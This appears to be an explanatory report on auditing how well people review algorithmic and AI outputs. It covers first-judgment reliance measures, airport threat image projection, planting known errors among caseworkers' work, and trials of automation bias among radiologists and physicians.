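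First judgments also explain why F caught so few errors. F overrode only 5 of the 30 wrong outputs, or 17 percent, but had answered 20 of those 30 cases correctly before seeing the output. A manager who saw only the catch rate could not tell that F often knew the right answer. The rate is the share of cases F first answered correctly (20/30) multiplied by the share of those in which F kept that answer (5/20). In 15 of the 25 cases where F accepted a wrong output, F's first answer had been right. Training in the benefit rules might help with the other ten, but it would do little for those 15, because F already knew the answer.

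### What the experiments have found

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave online participants sixteen logic questions with four possible answers each. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The main results come from two batches of six questions. In each batch, the researchers set the AI to be right on four questions and wrong on two. They analysed data from 249 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks.

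The participants' final answers were right 56.9 percent of the time. The AI was right on two-thirds of the questions, so participants would have scored higher by always copying it. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 45.3 percent of the time, and 66.5 percent of all final answers matched the AI's. If participants almost never abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, about 39 percent of first answers already matched, and more than half of the final agreement existed before anyone saw the AI's advice.

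He and colleagues also asked people how many questions they thought they had answered correctly. In the first batch, those who guessed too low and those who guessed exactly right followed the AI about equally often, with agreement fractions of 0.70 and 0.69 and switch fractions of 0.50 and 0.53. But those who guessed too low were much better at keeping their correct answers when the AI was wrong, with a relative self-reliance of 0.67 compared with 0.41.

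This comparison illustrates the measures better than it supports a conclusion about modesty. Each batch contained only two wrong outputs, so each person's relative self-reliance rests on at most two cases. The researchers also formed the groups by comparing people's guesses with their actual scores, so people who did well by luck were more likely to be placed in the group that had guessed too low. The same problem affects their test of a tutorial, which showed people their mistakes and the AI's. Afterwards, relative self-reliance fell from 0.72 to 0.30 among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 0.29 to 0.52 among those who had overestimated themselves. Both shifts could have occurred because luck evened out in the second batch. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect, which He and colleagues attribute to opposite effects in the two groups cancelling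 out. Applying the same grouping to the participants who had no tutorial would show whether the tutorial or luck explains the shifts.

Many experimenters have used these measures to test whether explaining the advice helps, as Schemmer and colleagues did with 200 participants. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 percent compared with explanations based on features of the case. They lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent compared with no explanation. These wide intervals leave the size of both effects uncertain, but the directions are consistent with examples making people more willing to follow advice whether or not it was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that explanations and similar aids have rarely produced the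 expected benefits.

A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as better recognition of errors, because the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. When most of the advice is correct, such a score will rise if participants simply follow advice more often.

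A reviewer's first judgment can also match the system's while their reasons differ. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with replies written by language models. The 121 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but justified it with a competing value. The second used the participant's own values to justify the opposite option, and the third matched the participant on both. When asked which chatbot they would consult, participants chose the second in 40 percent of cases, more often than either of the others.

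That figure doesn't measure how often people defer, because participants were choosing an adviser rather than revising a decision, and Park and colleagues inferred their positions from the questionnaire instead of asking for a first answer. Still, it shows that people care about the reasons for a recommendation separately from its conclusion. An official might want to refuse a claim because the income is too high, while the system recommends refusal because the address is suspicious. Her acceptance would count as agreement because her first judgment matches the output, but she has never assessed the reason that the claimant will read in the letter. Asking for a one-line reason with each first judgment would expose such cases.

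### One word for several measures

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and the truth. Another ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two took a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. The same sequence of events gets a different label under each approach.

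| First judgment → advice → final decision | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong → correct → correct | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Correct → wrong → wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The choice of definition changes the measured rate of over-reliance. Reviewer F accepted 25 of 30 wrong outputs, which is an over-reliance of 83 percent by the traditional definition. In 20 of those 30 cases F had initially been right, and F accepted the wrong output in 15 of them, or 75 percent. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 15 cases by all 60 initial disagreements, which gives 25 percent. A claim that some design "cut over-reliance to 25 percent" is therefore hard to interpret without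 the denominator. The older measures also need checking, because the same appendix inverts the formula for the weight of advice. With that formula, the move from 40 to 55 on advice of 60 would score 1.33 instead of 0.75.

Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded a decision before showing the advice, which suggests that researchers agree much more on the design than on the calculations. Twenty also used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. Their figures are therefore weak evidence of how a trained caseworker treats a system she uses every day, particularly since professionals behaved differently from lay people in Logg and colleagues' work.

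Most of the experiments also included questionnaires about trust, confidence or usefulness, but these cannot replace the behavioural measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, so their statements accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed the recommendations.

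### How asking first changes the reviewer

A reviewer who has to answer first may defer less than usual. In experiments described by He and colleagues, Buçinca and co-authors tried three ways of making people think before they followed an AI, one of which was to have them decide before seeing its advice. These measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. In the re-arrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people who predicted first also lost less accuracy through their overall level of reliance. This design therefore probably reduces the deference it is meant to measure, which would make everyday review look more independent than it is.

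A switch can be justified. The system may have matched the claim against payroll records that the official could not see, and if the output displays the record, a careful reviewer should change her answer. She may also notice her own mistake on a second reading. Researchers can estimate the effect of rereading by showing some participants their first answer again without any advice and counting how many change it. To account for new information, they can provide the same file at both steps or record whether the reviewer opened the new evidence before switching. But even an output shown without evidence carries some information if the system is usually right. The design measures the output's influence, and researchers need some evidence of why the reviewer switched before they can call that influence deference.

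Reviewers can also treat the first answer as a formality. He and colleagues disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on each question and planted instructions in the text to catch people who were not reading, and 65 of their 314 recruits still failed at least one of these checks. An official with a full caseload might enter "pay" for every claim before looking at the output. She would then appear to disagree with every refusal and switch each time, so her switch fraction would be 100 percent without reflecting any judgment. Reading times would help identify such answers, as would comparing her answers with a colleague's.

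Recording a first judgment is simple when the output is a score or a yes-or-no decision. But a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out. If a social worker had to write her own assessment before reviewing an AI-written one, there would be little point in using the system. She could instead record only her conclusion and the few facts that matter most, but this would leave the rest of the AI's draft untested.

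### Using first judgments on live cases

An organisation needs first judgments on only a random sample of cases. Its software could select the sample, hide the algorithm's output until the reviewer has entered an answer and a short reason, and then show the output and record the final decision. The organisation could immediately calculate the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the reviewer switches to the algorithm's answer, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. A reviewer who switches in nearly every disagreement adds almost nothing to the algorithm, whether or not switching is sensible.

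The two measures of Schemmer and colleagues require someone to establish the correct answer only where the reviewer's first judgment differs from the system's output. In a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of the two is then correct. A panel could decide these cases without knowing which answer came from the system. For Reviewer F, it would read 60 files instead of 200, but it would miss the ten errors that F and the system shared.

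Wrong outputs are rare in an accurate system, so the sample has to be large. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong and reviewers working alone would get two-thirds of those cases right, 1,000 sampled cases yield about 33 from which to calculate relative self-reliance. An estimate of 0.5 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. If each first judgment adds ten minutes, the sample would take about 167 hours of staff time. A sample of this size might be enough to estimate relative self-reliance for a whole office, but not to rank individual reviewers.

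Random selection also lets the office measure how much reviewers' decisions change when they record their own answer first. Suppose it samples 1,000 of 20,000 cases, and reviewers override 9 percent of outputs in the sample but 4 percent in the rest. The two sets of files differ only by chance, so the five-point gap (with a margin of error of about two points) comes from asking first. In roughly one case in twenty, or more if some decisions changed in the other direction, the result depended on whether the reviewer answered before seeing the system's output. The gap alone doesn't show that the extra overrides were improvements, since people may also cling to a wrong answer once they have written it down. To find out, the office would have to compare error rates in the two sets, and so would need to establish the right answers in a sample of the ordinary cases too.

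## Planted threats in airport baggage screening

An organisation can plant cases whose right answers it already knows among people's ordinary work, so that it does not have to establish those answers afterwards. Airports do this on a large scale with threat image projection (TIP), software that adds images of weapons and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags.

### How the test works

For cabin baggage, TIP has four steps:

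1. The software picks a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a gun, knife or bomb, and projects it at a random position onto the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.
2. The screener inspects the image and presses a button if they suspect a prohibited item.
3. The system immediately shows whether the image contained a projection. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
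4. The system logs a hit if the screener detected the projected item. If the screener didn't respond in time, it logs a miss and displays a message.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports usually project threat images onto 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener's hit rate is the share of these images that they detect. In the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold must take additional training, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their hit rates.

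TIP screeners inspect an image, whereas people who review automated decisions also see an algorithm's output. The machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automated explosive detection, so screeners could miss a bomb by searching too quickly or failing to recognise it, but not by deferring to the machine. A screener's response is therefore closer to a first judgment than to a decision to accept or override. Someone who detects 90 percent of guns unaided might detect fewer if software had already marked the bags as safe. Airport hit rates can't predict catch rates in a benefits office, but airports' experience shows how many planted cases a fair score requires and how planting them affects people's work.

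### How many planted images a score needs

Each screener gets a different, random set of projected images, so scores depend partly on luck. Buser and colleagues measured how much, using four years of cabin baggage data from one European airport. The data covered 728 screeners and 1,199,838 TIP events, each consisting of one projected image and the screener's response.

They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The underlying model treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error. If true scores have variance T across screeners and the errors have variance E, then

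reliability = T / (T + E)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variance in scores comes from real differences and 20 percent from error.

Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers often estimate split-half reliability. They divide each person's events into two halves, calculate a hit rate for each half, and measure how strongly the two rates correlate across people. If screeners' hit rates differed only by luck, a high rate in one half would not predict a high rate in the other. Buser and colleagues paired each screener's consecutive events and randomly split each pair between the halves, so that both halves covered the same period. They repeated the split 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

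This correlation gives the reliability of a test only half as long as the real one. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability r of one test into that of a test k times as long:

reliability of the longer test = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The formula holds because errors average out. A test with k times as many events leaves the true variance at T but reduces the error variance to E/k, so reliability becomes T / (T + E/k), which is equivalent to the formula. For example, if two sets of 50 events correlate at 0.54, the reliability of all 100 is 2 × 0.54 / 1.54, or 0.70.

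The derivation assumes every image tests the same ability and the errors are independent. TIP might break these assumptions, because airports change their image libraries and screeners' performance can change over six months. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation directly for halves of 5 to 50 events and found it closely matched the formula's predictions. They used the formula to calculate how many events each screener would need in a half-year. The brackets show the share of screeners who had fewer events.

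| | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 (16%) | 159 (25%) | 357 (52%) |
| Eighth half-year | 189 (53%) | 324 (82%) | 728 (100%) |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as the minimum for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory training, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The airport projected items onto 2.9 percent of images, so a screener had to inspect about 3,200 bags to collect 93 events and about 16,600 to collect 481. A caseworker reviewing 20 files a day would need about eight months to finish 3,200.

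The required number doubled over the four years because hit rates rose. The average hit rate was below 90 percent in the first five half-years, but as more screeners approached 100 percent, the differences between them shrank faster than the measurement error did. This is a ceiling effect, in which a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from excellent ones. It is unclear from the data whether the screeners improved or learned to recognise the stored images, although the airport reported replacing at least a tenth of the images each year.

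An individual score can be precise even when reliability is low. If a screener's true hit rate is 80 percent, a score from 100 events has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. At a true rate of 95 percent, the margin is only about 4 points. Managers need a small margin of error to judge whether someone meets a fixed pass mark, but they need high reliability to rank staff. As hit rates approach 100 percent, the test therefore becomes better for checking pass marks and worse for ranking.

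Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, had already found how much the choice of images matters. They compared each screener's hit rate on odd days with the same screener's hit rate on even days. For 333 cabin baggage screeners, the two rates correlated at only 0.33 even after seven months. For 74 screeners of hold (checked) baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

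The cabin screeners had hit rates near the maximum, whereas the hold screeners saw harder images. The hold system also showed complete stored images, so a given bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag, and the difficulty of each image stayed constant. In cabin baggage, a gun may appear in an almost empty bag for one screener and behind a laptop for another.

Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent. This would help managers compare screeners with one another, but it would make hit rates harder to compare over time. If an airport swaps easy images for hard ones, its hit rate can fall even though its screeners are as good as before.

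### Whether scores reflect the detection of real items

TIP scores could be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Buser and colleagues compared them with the results of covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The study used almost 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners. For each test, the researchers averaged the screener's TIP results from the six months before and after it, and adjusted for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine.

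Screeners with higher TIP hit rates were more likely to find the real items. An increase of one standard deviation in the TIP hit rate multiplied the odds of success (the chance of finding the item divided by the chance of missing it) by 1.46 in the paper's results table and 1.48 in its text. Given the average hit rate of 79 percent in covert tests, the smaller figure implies a success rate of roughly 85 percent for a screener one standard deviation above the mean and 72 percent for a screener one standard deviation below it. TIP therefore gives useful information about who is better at finding real items, although the difference is modest. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Mitroff and co-authors, which found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

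The TIP hit rate was higher than the covert-test rate, so a screener who detects 90 percent of projections will probably detect fewer than 90 percent of real threats. The size of the gap is less certain because the success rate in covert tests depends heavily on how well the testers hide the item. The odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of the odds in the simplest ones, so an airport could raise or lower its 79 percent success rate by changing the mix of simple and complex tests.

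One likely reason for the gap is that some projections look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport, with at least 12 rating each image. They judged that 24 percent contained artefacts, which are visible faults in how the software had combined the two images. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed clothes. They also judged that 26 percent showed unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. They found at least one of these problems in 34 percent of the images.

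Most of the problems arose when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray. Screeners found fault with 65 percent of those images, compared with 8 percent of projections into bags. In bags, the threat items that screeners at the airport missed more often tended to appear in more realistic images, which supports the idea that unrealistic images inflate the score. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting threats into bags more often, but still using trays sometimes so that screeners keep checking them.

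These ratings are a limited measure of realism because screeners rarely see a real bomb and may not know what one looks like on an X-ray. Screeners can also report only the faults they consciously notice, and the researchers studied only one type of system at one airport. Wherever people plant test cases, a worker who learns to recognise them can score well without being good at the job.

### Hit rates without false alarms

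A screener who pressed the button for every bag would detect every projected threat and score 100 percent. Calculating a screener's sensitivity (d′) also requires the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless bags the screener stops.

Suppose two screeners each detect 90 percent of projected threats, but Screener G sends 2 percent of harmless bags for a search and Screener H sends 19 percent. By the equal-width formula, G has a d′ of 3.3 and H has a d′ of 2.2. Both would get the same TIP score, although G is much better at telling threats from harmless bags and H relies more on being ready to stop bags.

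Differences of this size may be realistic. In the cabin baggage study by Hofer and Schwaninger, the share of bags that screeners stopped when there was no projection ranged from 0 to 19 percent. The system also counted bags in which the screener had found a real prohibited item, so not all of these stops were false alarms. Buser and colleagues had only total counts of such stops, and many involved oversized liquids or electronics that passengers had not taken out. They therefore could not calculate sensitivity either.

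The link between TIP scores and covert tests doesn't solve this problem. A screener who stops bags readily will find more projected threats and more real ones, so both hit rates can rise together without any difference in sensitivity.

The system for hold baggage can measure false alarms because it plants images of harmless bags as well as dangerous ones. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, half of the planted images contained no threat, so every alarm on those images was a mistake. Airports can't use this method for cabin baggage when screeners can see the actual bags and would notice a mismatch. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording real finds separately and subtracting them from the other alarms. A hand search shows whether a stopped bag contains a threat, so it is easier to check a screener's alarm than to decide whether an official was right to override a benefit decision.

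### How planted threats change the search

Real bombs and guns are extremely rare at checkpoints, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Studies have found it in professional airport screeners and medical specialists as well as in students. Signal detection theory predicts part of the effect, because observers should require stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rarer. People may also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing.

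Airports use TIP partly to counter this effect by making threats seem more common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in four laboratory experiments in which students searched for letters among similar shapes.

In the first experiment, 102 participants looked for a T among Ls. They received no feedback on the 250 ordinary trials, 10 percent of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 more trials that all contained a T and ended with feedback. Participants detected more Ts on the ordinary trials when the session included these planted Ts, and false alarms remained rare. Grouping the extra trials into a single block, half of them with a T, helped about as much.

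The second experiment had two possible targets, the letters T and O, and the researchers varied which one they planted. The larger a letter's share of the planted trials, the more participants improved at finding it. When every planted trial contained the same letter, participants improved at finding that letter but not the other.

In the third experiment, detection rose from 68.0 percent without planted trials to 75.6 percent with them. Eye tracking suggested that this was because participants looked first at shapes resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often. When that was the O, for example, they looked first at the Qs. They didn't inspect noticeably more shapes before deciding that there was no target.

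The fourth experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. Detection of the frequently planted target rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent across all participants, and rose significantly even among those who received no feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted trials work mainly by making a target seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it detected more targets overall. That evidence is weak, because the group's advantage was not measurably larger in the block with feedback than in the block without it, and the two groups may have differed in ability.

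These benefits are unlikely to be the same size at airports. In the first experiment, the 50 scattered trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 percent, whereas TIP raises it from almost nothing to a few percent. Letters are also much more uniform than weapons. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied images of guns, knives and bombs might help people find weapons in general, but they did not test this. They do cite earlier research that found higher threat detection at airports with TIP than at airports without it.

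If planted threats improve detection, TIP changes what it measures. The hit rate describes screeners who expect a threat every few dozen bags, so it can't show how well they would do without TIP. This matters little if TIP runs all the time, because the improvement is then part of normal screening. But an office that planted errors for one month and then stopped would probably overestimate its reviewers' catch rate for the rest of the year.

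The match between planted and real threats matters even when the test runs continuously. If screeners learn to look for the kinds of bomb in the library, their hit rate will rise while their ability to spot a new design stays the same. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projection. They also recommend frequent covert tests, which remind screeners that real items can appear and test hand searches and pat-downs.

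### Missing results in the United States

A test is useful only if organisations run it and keep the results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees screening at nearly 440 American airports, requires officials at each one to report threat image projection (TIP) results every month and to send screeners who score below a target for remedial training. *Aviation Security* (2016), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that nearly 14 percent of airports reported no TIP results for fiscal year 2013.

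TSA gave two main explanations for the missing results. When some airports installed new X-ray machines between 2009 and 2012, the software was incompatible and TIP stayed off for an extended period. Older machines could run TIP but could not upload results automatically, and staff at some airports didn't send them by hand. Some small airports also had no commercial flights for part of the year. The national database could not be used to tell whether an airport with missing results had tested its screeners, and TSA had no process for checking which airports had reported. By 2014, all airports in the two largest categories were sending at least some data, but reporting from the smallest airports had generally worsened.

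GAO considered the data too incomplete to describe national trends. TSA had not analysed them for trends either, because it saw TIP as a tool for local managers. Officials at all ten airports that GAO contacted said they used the results to decide who needed training.

TSA tightened its reporting in October 2016, when it issued new instructions and began sending regional managers monthly lists of airports with missing results. In one region GAO describes, four airports were listed. Officials obtained the data from three of them, and the fourth had too few passengers to produce any. In July 2017, after analysing several months of results, TSA concluded that TIP kept screeners vigilant but was of little use for designing training, because the software inserts images at random. It decided to rely instead on intelligence about threats, image-interpretation sessions and covert tests, even though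 it had found in 2015 that some of its earlier covert-test results were probably too high. GAO accepted these steps and closed its recommendations.

Airports are now changing equipment again, this time to computed tomography scanners. *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), from the American airline trade association A4A, cites a TSA estimate that the scanners will not reach every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049 at current funding. The last equipment change left some airports without TIP, and because TSA does not publish screeners' scores, outsiders would struggle to tell whether this was happening again.

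## Planted errors in the work of people who review algorithms

An office that reviews automated decisions can test its staff by mixing cases with known answers into their ordinary work, as airports do with screeners. Reviewers also see the system's output, so they can miss a planted error either because they lack the skill to recognise it or because they have the skill but defer to the system.

### Designing the audit

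Suppose a benefits office wants to know how many of its system's errors officials catch. An audit could run as follows:

1. An audit team collects outputs that it knows to be wrong, either past errors of the system or correct outputs that the team has altered.
2. The team adds outputs that it knows to be correct.
3. The software places both kinds at random among the officials' ordinary cases, with nothing to distinguish them.
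4. When an official decides a planted case, the software sends the decision to the audit team and blocks any letter or payment.
5. The team calculates the catch rate from the planted errors and the false override rate from the planted correct outputs.

Past errors look realistic, but the office knows only the ones someone noticed. Claimants appeal against wrong refusals but seldom complain about overpayments, so errors collected from appeals would include few overpayments. The office can get a better mix by having a panel thoroughly re-examine a random sample of decided cases. Hospitals could collect errors in a similar way. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who advises each hospital to test its AI regularly on a separate set of local cases. She wants to catch changes in accuracy after software updates, but the same tests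 would supply fresh errors for planting.

Altering a correct output is quicker but easier to get wrong. If the team changes only the final answer, the explanation beside it may still support the original one, and the mismatch would reveal that the case was planted. Corrupting the system's input data is safer. For example, the team can enter a monthly income of £1,400 as £4,100 and let the system produce its own score, explanation and letter. The official still has the payslip, so a careful check would reveal the error.

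The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose the team plants 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and officials catch 45 of the obvious ones (90 percent) and 25 of the subtle ones (50 percent). The overall catch rate is 70 percent, but if only a fifth of the system's real errors are obvious, the rate for real errors would be 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent. The team should report a catch rate for each type of error and weight the rates by how common each type is. Planted cases must also follow the same route as real cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the system sends officials only its low-confidence cases, planting an error in a high-confidence case would test a situation that does not arise.

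Closed cases with changed names are the safest test material, because nobody is waiting for the decision. They need supporting records, since an official who looks up the claimant in another database and finds nobody will guess that the case is a test. Altering the output on a live claim avoids that problem but puts a real person at risk if the safeguard that blocks the wrong decision fails. Even if the safeguard works, someone has to restore the original output and arrange a proper review, so the claimant waits longer.

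Planted errors are harder to score when a decision has more than two possible answers, because an official can reject the planted error and still choose a wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study with trainee doctors reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. A different mistake doesn't fit that definition, but it isn't a success either. An audit should count it separately, as a sign that the official noticed a problem but could not solve it.

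### How many planted cases an audit needs

If officials catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

where p is the measured catch rate and n is the number of planted errors. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from 72 to 88 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors.

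The formula fails when an official misses nothing, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose an official catches all 60 planted errors. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of catching all 60 would be (1 − m)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when m is 4.9 percent, so the official may still miss nearly one error in twenty. This upper limit is roughly 3/n when an official catches all n planted errors, so an office would need about 300 planted errors with no misses to show that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

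Comparing two reviewers takes more cases, because luck affects both scores. If their true catch rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of planted errors that each must review is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

| True catch rates | Planted errors per reviewer |
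|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 80% and 85% | about 900 |

If an official reviews 40 outputs a day and one in 50 is a planted error, the official sees four planted errors in a working week. Collecting 200 would take almost a year, and by then the system and the official's habits may both have changed. A team of 20 such officials sees 80 a week, so the office could estimate the team's catch rate to within 8 percentage points in less than two weeks.

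That estimate describes the officials who took part. To generalise to others doing the same job, the office has to allow for the similarity between results from the same person. Statisticians do this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. With a ρ of 0.05, 100 planted errors count as about 83 independent ones if they are spread evenly over 20 officials, but only about 29 if they are split between two.

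A team average can also hide someone who isn't checking at all. If nineteen officials each catch 84 percent of planted errors and one catches none, the average is still 80 percent. Such an extreme case takes only a few planted errors to detect. An official who catches 80 percent on average would miss five in a row only about once in 3,000 times, so five straight misses are a good reason to look into someone's work, even though five results are far too few for a ranking.

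Measuring the rate of false overrides requires a large separate sample of correct outputs, because false overrides are usually rare. An official who overrides 4 of 200 planted correct outputs has a measured rate of 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 5 percent. In an office where 9,500 of 10,000 outputs are correct, that interval corresponds to between roughly 50 and 475 correct outputs wrongly overridden.

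### Trials with wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested professionals by giving them wrong advice in controlled experiments. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard label that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

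| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the last group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Its members averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists departed from correct suggestions 20 percent of the time, about as often as they reached the right category when the suggestion was wrong. The right-hand column is a lower limit on the catch rate because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one still counted as incorrect.

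Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment cannot show how many of the twelve they would have got wrong unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the percentages to practice, since the AI was simulated. It is hard to say whether readers would catch more or fewer errors in practice. Readers who meet an error in almost every third case may grow suspicious and catch more in the trial than they would at work. But they may also take less care when no patient is waiting, and so catch fewer.

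*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison by testing the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The researchers left the tool's output unaltered and chose cases it had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 women without cancer in whom it had marked something.

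Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. An audit that recorded only the second figure would have attributed the full 61 percent miss rate to deference, although readers missed 29 percent without AI. The readings with AI always came second, so practice or memory could have affected them, but seeing the same image again would more likely help readers than lower their detection rate by 32 points.

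The tool's false alarms had no such effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the women it wrongly flagged when they used AI, compared with 21 percent without it. One explanation is that a prompt with a low score may reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces an example in which the tool made three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. The number of readers who wrongly marked something fell from six to two.

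False alarms may sway less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 19 of 30. Each group had only three people, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. An office should therefore plant errors in both directions, such as wrong refusals and wrong payments, and report the results for each separately.

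Planted errors also work with written advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in the use and critical evaluation of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know which version each participant had received scored the answers against a rubric.

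The group with unchanged recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the group with three of its six recommendations altered. Since the other three were sound in both groups, the 14-point gap over all six cases implies a gap of about 29 points on the altered three, if the errors didn't lower accuracy on the others. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect was probably larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

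The same method can compare ways of organising the review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on evaluations by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The score combines cases with and without errors, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors. An office that ran such a comparison with planted cases should report the catch rate and the false override rate for each version of the review.

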